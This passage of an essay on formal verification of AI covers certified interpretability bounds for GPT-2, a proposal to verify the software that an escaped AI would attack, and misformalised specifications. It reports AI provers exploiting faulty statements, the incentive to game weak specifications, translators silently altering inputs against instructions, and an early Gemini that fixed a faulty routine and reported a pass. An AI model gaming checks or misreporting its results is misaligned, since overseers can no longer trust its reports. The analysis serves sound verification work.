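The most relevant newer result is less rigorous but applies to a much larger model, the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change very slightly. The method approximates the network near one input and enlarges its bound by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples at one tested size of change, but some of its certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, it certified 40%, and random sampling and deliberate attacks found no wrong certificates in 450 checks on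 GPT-2 and a smaller model.

Those checks used only 150 different samples. If we treat the samples as independent, finding no errors is consistent with an error rate of up to about 2%. The attacks may also have missed some errors. The only support for the factor of 2 is that it has worked so far, so these certificates are closer to good experimental evidence than to proofs. They also cover only tiny changes to a single text. A model with 100 billion parameters would be about 800 times larger than this version of GPT-2.

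### Verifying the software around a model

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, regards Compact Proofs as roughly a negative result. Even for a toy task, Gross and colleagues got the computation their proofs required only slightly below the cube of the network's width. Dougherty concludes that proofs about real models would require far too much computation, and that people should stop trying to verify trained networks and instead verify the ordinary software around them.

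The errors that compound from layer to layer are a much more serious obstacle than the cubic growth in computation, because extra computing power doesn't remove them. Even for a network 10,000 units wide, the cube comes to a trillion operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in a small fraction of a second. The compounding errors still support the same conclusion about large language models, and the 2026 results above don't overturn it. The argument is weaker for small controllers, because the network may have only a few inputs, the property may be easy to state, and verifiers already prove useful properties.

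Dougherty instead proposes hardening the software that an escaped or misused AI system would have to attack, such as the programs that control remote access to servers, and building a verified interface between an AI system and the world. As in proof-carrying code, whatever the system writes would need to come with a proof that it meets a specification, which the people in charge would provide. The proofs are feasible because conventional software has loops and other structure that make induction possible. Induction can't be used this way on a trained network unless somebody finds similar structure in its weights.

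Dougherty treats verified software as one layer of protection among several, and does not claim that it would contain an AI system of unlimited ability, because a proof shows only that code matches its specification. An attacker can still use a side channel that the specification leaves out, such as the timing of responses or the power a chip consumes. Dougherty bets that AI systems will become very good at writing proofs before they can defeat all the layers.

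Dougherty recommends the interface mainly for pure functions, which take an input, return an output and do nothing else. A function that sorts a list can be specified in a line or two. Code that sends an email or moves money changes things outside itself, and its specification would have to describe those changes. Dougherty thinks practical methods for this are still a long way off.

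## Whether the proved statement says what was meant

Dougherty's plan leaves the specification to the people in charge, and they can't use a proof checker to find out whether they have written the right one. The checker compares a proof with a formal statement, but it can't compare that statement with an intention, because an intention is not a string of symbols. Someone could write her intention as a second formula and have the checker confirm that the two formulas are equivalent, but she would still have to judge whether the second formula matches her intention.

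### A robot that never detects anyone

Suppose a warehouse wants its delivery robots to slow down near people. An engineer writes the rule "whenever a person is detected, speed stays at or below 1 metre per second". If $D(t)$ means that the robot detects a person at time $t$, and $v(t)$ is its speed, the specification is

$$\forall t\;\big(D(t) \rightarrow v(t) \le 1\big).$$

A robot with an unplugged camera satisfies the specification even if it drives through a crowd at 5 metres per second. $D(t)$ is never true, and an if-then statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. The proof takes a line or two, and a correct checker will accept it.

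The engineer can repair the rule, but each repair brings in something new that somebody has to judge:

| Repair | Problem it fixes | What someone must now judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "is detected" with "is within 3 metres" | The blind robot complies | What counts as a person, and whether the world model correctly links camera images to people |
| Allow half a second to slow down | No fast robot can comply when someone steps out from behind a shelf | Whether 2.5 metres of travel at full speed is too far |
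| Apply the limit to every moving part | A parked robot may swing its arm at 4 metres per second | Whether the load it carries is a part |
| Require each delivery within ten minutes | A robot that never moves complies | Which rule gives way when a crowd blocks the aisle |

The repaired rule is much better than the original, but the engineer would discover some of these problems much sooner than others. Without the half-second allowance, the rule is too strict, so her proof attempt fails and she finds out why. The blind camera makes the proof easier, so no failed attempt leads her to the problem. Mistakes that weaken a specification are therefore the dangerous ones, and an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs has a strong incentive to find them.

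A theorem about an ordinary program can also fail to say what was meant. Someone might translate a Python program into Lean and prove that the translation gives the same answer whenever the original finishes. If the original never finishes, any translation satisfies that statement.

### What the lean-zip theorem covers

lean-zip, a Lean rewrite of zlib, is a good test of how much a clear specification can leave out. Its main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data at every compression level, as long as the original is smaller than $1{,}024^3$ bytes (about a gigabyte). De Moura (2026) reproduces the theorem in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*

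This is most of what people want from a compression library. However, two programs that only copy their input would also satisfy the theorem, without compressing anything. So would a pair of programs with a private format that no other software can read. The evidence against both possibilities comes from testing. De Moura reports that the Lean version passed zlib's existing tests. The theorem also doesn't cover larger files. He describes the size limit as a by-product of how the AI built its proof, and expects that a human engineer would have removed it.

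*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes a weekend attack on lean-zip by Anthropic's Claude. Kirancodes first deleted the theorems and documentation because Claude might give up early if it learned that the code was verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software many altered inputs to see whether it crashes. They ran the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours and led to the discovery of two faults.

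One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. The header of a ZIP file gives the size of its contents, and lean-zip used this number without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had written a specification for this part, so there was no proof that could have failed.

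The other fault was in Lean's runtime. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $n + 24$, but its arithmetic wrapped around at $2^{64}$. A request for $2^{64} - 1$ bytes therefore reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could write past the end of that space. According to Lean (2026), a release on 14 April fixed the fault, and such requests now produce an out-of-memory error.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in the compression and decompression code that the proofs covered, which kirancodes considers the more remarkable result. Some of the credit should go to Lean itself, which prevents many memory errors even in code without proofs. Fuzzers that look for crashes can also miss a program that returns the wrong data without crashing, which is the kind of error the theorem excludes.

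Even the official description of Deflate, the compression format zlib uses, needed interpretation. Senjak and Hofmann (2016), in *An implementation of Deflate in Coq*, found several unclear points in it and wrote a mathematical version to resolve them. Senjak (2018) named a "well-tested formalization of the standard" as the main contribution of his doctoral thesis, ahead of the verified program.

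### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematicians now have considerable experience with faulty statements, because they give AI systems thousands of statements to prove. *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection that Google DeepMind started, contains 7,559 statements in Lean. The paper about it, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), uses the word misformalisation for a formal statement that does not capture the intended one. Sometimes the formaliser mistranslates a clear sentence, and sometimes the sentence itself is wrong or leaves out a condition that experts take for granted. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations so far.

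Many of the best-known cases come from the hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős left behind. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that he sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, had to work out the most sensible version of each. The AI company Harmonic has a system called Aristotle that proves theorems in Lean. The mathematician John Baez notes that Aristotle found a trivial proof for problem 480 by exploiting an error in the formal statement.

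Problem 124 was less clear-cut. Nguyễn (2025) opened a thread about Aristotle's proof, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, on the Lean forum in November 2025. There the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement before everyone got excited. The statement did contain an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. However, the proof was of an easier version than the one Erdős had posed in an earlier paper, and that harder version remained open.

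At first, nobody was sure what Erdős had meant by problem 728. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced an Aristotle proof of one version on 4 January. Forum participants then agreed on the version that Erdős probably intended, and the next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to it. The checker could accept a proof of either version, but people who knew Erdős's work had to choose between them.

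Some systems now write the statement as well as the proof. For *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), researchers described the problem to a system called AxiomProver in ordinary mathematical language and told it to state and prove the conjecture in Lean. It returned one file with the statement and another with the proof, and the kernel could check only the proof.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a DeepMind project in which experts graded 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". It presents formal proof as the remedy, which is only partly right, because a formal proof would expose a broken argument but not a misreading of the problem.

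### Division by zero

A statement can also fail to say what was meant because its symbols behave differently in the formal language. In ordinary mathematics 1/0 has no value, but Lean's library sets any number divided by zero to 0, because proofs are simpler when every division has a value. This causes no contradiction, since the law $(a/b) \times b = a$ requires that $b$ is not zero.

Lean defines division by zero as 0, which can make a specification accept cases it was meant to exclude. Suppose a regulator requires that a robot's failures divided by its trials be at most 0.01. An untested robot has 0 failures in 0 trials, and since 0/0 is 0 in Lean, it meets the requirement.

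Subtraction can cause a similar mistake. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. The digital toy car records distances in whole metres. If its designer writes the safety rule as "the gap minus the stopping distance is at least 0", the rule holds in every state, including one with a gap of 3 metres and a stopping distance of 40. Writing "the stopping distance is at most the gap" avoids the problem, but the two versions seem equivalent to a reader who doesn't know Lean's convention.

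### How often automatic translation goes wrong

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, tested automatically translating problems into Lean and then proving them, using miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems. Earlier work had reported success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proving, which would suggest about 67% for both steps together. The best combination of translator and prover succeeded on about 36%. In more than half of the problems, the benchmark's own formal statement did not match the English one, and many of the formal statements were much easier. When Ospanov and colleagues corrected the benchmark, the best result rose to 70%.

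The 97% came from an automated judge, which has a language model translate the Lean statement back into English and compare it with the original. People who examined output from the same translator, Herald, accepted only 62.7% on one half of the benchmark and 69.7% on the other. For another translator, Kimina, the judge accepted about 98% and people accepted about 89%. Translators have probably improved since then, but the judge scored both of these too high, and many developers measure their progress with similar judges.

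*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts found that it misrepresented incorrect steps much more often than correct ones, with errors in 22 of 117 incorrect steps (nearly 19%) and 18 of 1,038 correct steps (under 2%). For example, if a student left out an operation and so multiplied matrices of incompatible sizes, a faithful translation would not compile. The system would then revise the translation until it compiled, removing the student's mistake despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

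*FaithformBench* (2026) calls this silent correction. In one of its examples, a step that starts from $3^x = 5$ should arrive at 45. The researchers changed 45 to 51, which made the step false. Kimina then declared $x$ to be a natural number, though it had correctly treated $x$ as a real number when the step was right. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the false conclusion followed from an impossible assumption, just as the speed limit followed from a detection that never happened. An early version of Google's Gemini did something similar with a program. When researchers asked it to test a deliberately faulty sorting routine, it rewrote the routine correctly, tested the corrected version, and reported a pass.

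Expert review can miss unfaithful statements. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*, but an audit of 100 of its statements found 14 that were unfaithful, and there may be more. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were no easier than intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. Only the three weak statements could produce a false success, but even 3% would be far too high for a safety certificate.

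### Ways to test a statement

People can test a formal statement without first having a perfect one to compare it with. Machines can do most of the work, but each test leaves something for a person to recognise:

| Test | What a machine can do | What a person must recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Derive expected consequences | Find and check the proofs | That these consequences ought to follow |
| Try known cases | Generate cases and see which ones the statement allows | Which cases are acceptable |
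| Compare independent versions | Prove them equivalent, or find a case where they differ | Which version is right about that case |
| Translate back into plain language | Write the translation | That it describes what she wanted |

Any of the four could expose the blind robot. We expect the engineer's rule to imply that a robot one metre from a person is moving slowly, but no prover can derive this because the rule doesn't connect detection with people.

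*Formal Conjectures* includes 2,144 small statements meant to test definitions, and contributors have proved nearly all of them. DeepMind's AlphaProof also regularly tries to prove and disprove everything in the collection. When it succeeds on a supposedly open problem, the statement is usually faulty. A surprisingly easy proof is therefore a useful warning, although a machine can't determine whether the statement is wrong or the open problem has been solved.

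ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) combines several tests in a small Lean program that decompresses Zstandard files. One part of the program builds a table from a list of probabilities, and the official standard supplies three sample tables that serve as known cases. Language models also proved four general properties, including that the table has the right size, in about 20 minutes. The formal statements are hard to read, so the post repeats each one in English.

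Checking a large specification takes many more test cases. Diminished Capacity's *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* describes how researchers tested mathematical definitions of the programming language C. They ran large collections of C programs through several compilers and compared the results with what the definitions predicted. Where the compilers disagreed, the researchers had to decide which behaviour was right.

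Comparing independent versions works best when one of them is simple. De Moura suggests using a slow program as the specification for a fast one. To specify sorting, for example, we could write a program that tries every ordering of a list until it finds one in which no number is smaller than the number before it. This is too slow to be practical, but most programmers can see that it is correct, and an AI system can then prove that the fast program always gives the same result. However, if people write both versions with the same misunderstanding, the proof will succeed without revealing it.

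It also helps to publish the statement before anyone has a proof. When OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, its Lean proof used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, changing only details such as imports and notation. The system that found the proof therefore could not make the statement easier to prove. Comparator can enforce the use of a fixed statement by checking a submitted proof against a theorem that somebody else wrote.

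Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, automate the testing of consequences. A language model reads the English statement and proposes facts that it should imply and facts that should imply it. A prover then tests the formal statement against both lists. Both are necessary because a formal statement that is too strong still implies everything the intended one does, and one that is too weak still follows from everything that implies the intended one.

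On 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, many with deliberate errors, the method caught 89.6% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 3% of the good ones. A language model acting as judge caught 63.3%. At these rates, if 140 of 1,000 statements were unfaithful, as in the *Formal Conjectures* audit, the method would catch about 125 and wrongly flag 26 good ones. Of the roughly 850 that passed, about 15, or 1.7%, would still be wrong. Real errors may well be harder to catch than deliberate ones, and the model that proposes the tests can misread the English just as the model that wrote the Lean did. Mohammad and Sheikh also describe "convention drift", in which a formal statement follows a different convention from the English one but gives the same result on every test.

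Translating a theorem back into plain language is the easiest test to run and probably the easiest to fool, as Herald's scores suggest. The theorem may read correctly even when a definition it relies on doesn't mean what was intended, and *MathAtlas* (2026) points out that earlier measures of faithfulness did not examine definitions. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) try to make such comparisons more precise by matching each English phrase with its Lean counterpart. They found that automatic methods still struggle when a phrase's meaning depends on context.

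### Checking the question

Brando Miranda (2026) writes in *Asking the Right Question*, "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Like Pollack, he would have people read the statement and what it depends on, but skip the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, takes one line to state, though its proof runs to hundreds of pages. In *Why Lean?*, chihchengliang (2026) cites an estimate that 95% to 99% of a formal project needs no human review if people trust Lean and its main library. In a project of 100,000 lines, that would leave 1,000 to 5,000 lines to read.

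Miranda also warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. He thinks the human part depends on "intent, taste, and knowing what you actually want", and doubts that people can hand it over to machines. That part consists of two jobs, and evidence can help more with one than with the other, although his description makes both sound like intuition.

One task is to judge whether a formal statement expresses something people already understand, such as Fermat's theorem, and that judgement can be revised. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* corrected 291 statements because a proof, a test or another reader revealed an error. Sometimes people also revise the original question. After several attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978, mathematicians realised that it needed extra conditions, and they rewrote the English version.

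Each correction still relies on something like intuition. Anyone who hears that a robot with an unplugged camera obeys the speed rule sees at once that the rule is bad, and would struggle to give a further argument for this. But this is a reaction to one concrete case, which other people can consider and dispute. Relying on it assumes much less than relying on a general feeling that a system is safe.

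Diminished Capacity compares verification to a ratchet because engineers can add requirements without giving up what they have already proved. Engineers had specified the output of their encryption devices before Paul Kocher showed that side channels such as timing and power use could reveal the secret keys. They could then also require and prove that every run takes the same time. But someone has to discover that a requirement is missing before engineers can add it, and until Kocher's discovery a device could fully meet its specification and still leak its keys.

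The other job is to decide what to ask for, and evidence can settle only part of that decision. De Moura observes that a specification for a medical device or a voting system contains values as well as logic. The warehouse's owner and its workers might agree on every fact about the robots, including how often a collision at 1 metre per second breaks a bone, and still disagree about whether 1 metre per second is slow enough. A formal specification states the speed limit explicitly, so both sides can debate it, but they still have to choose it.
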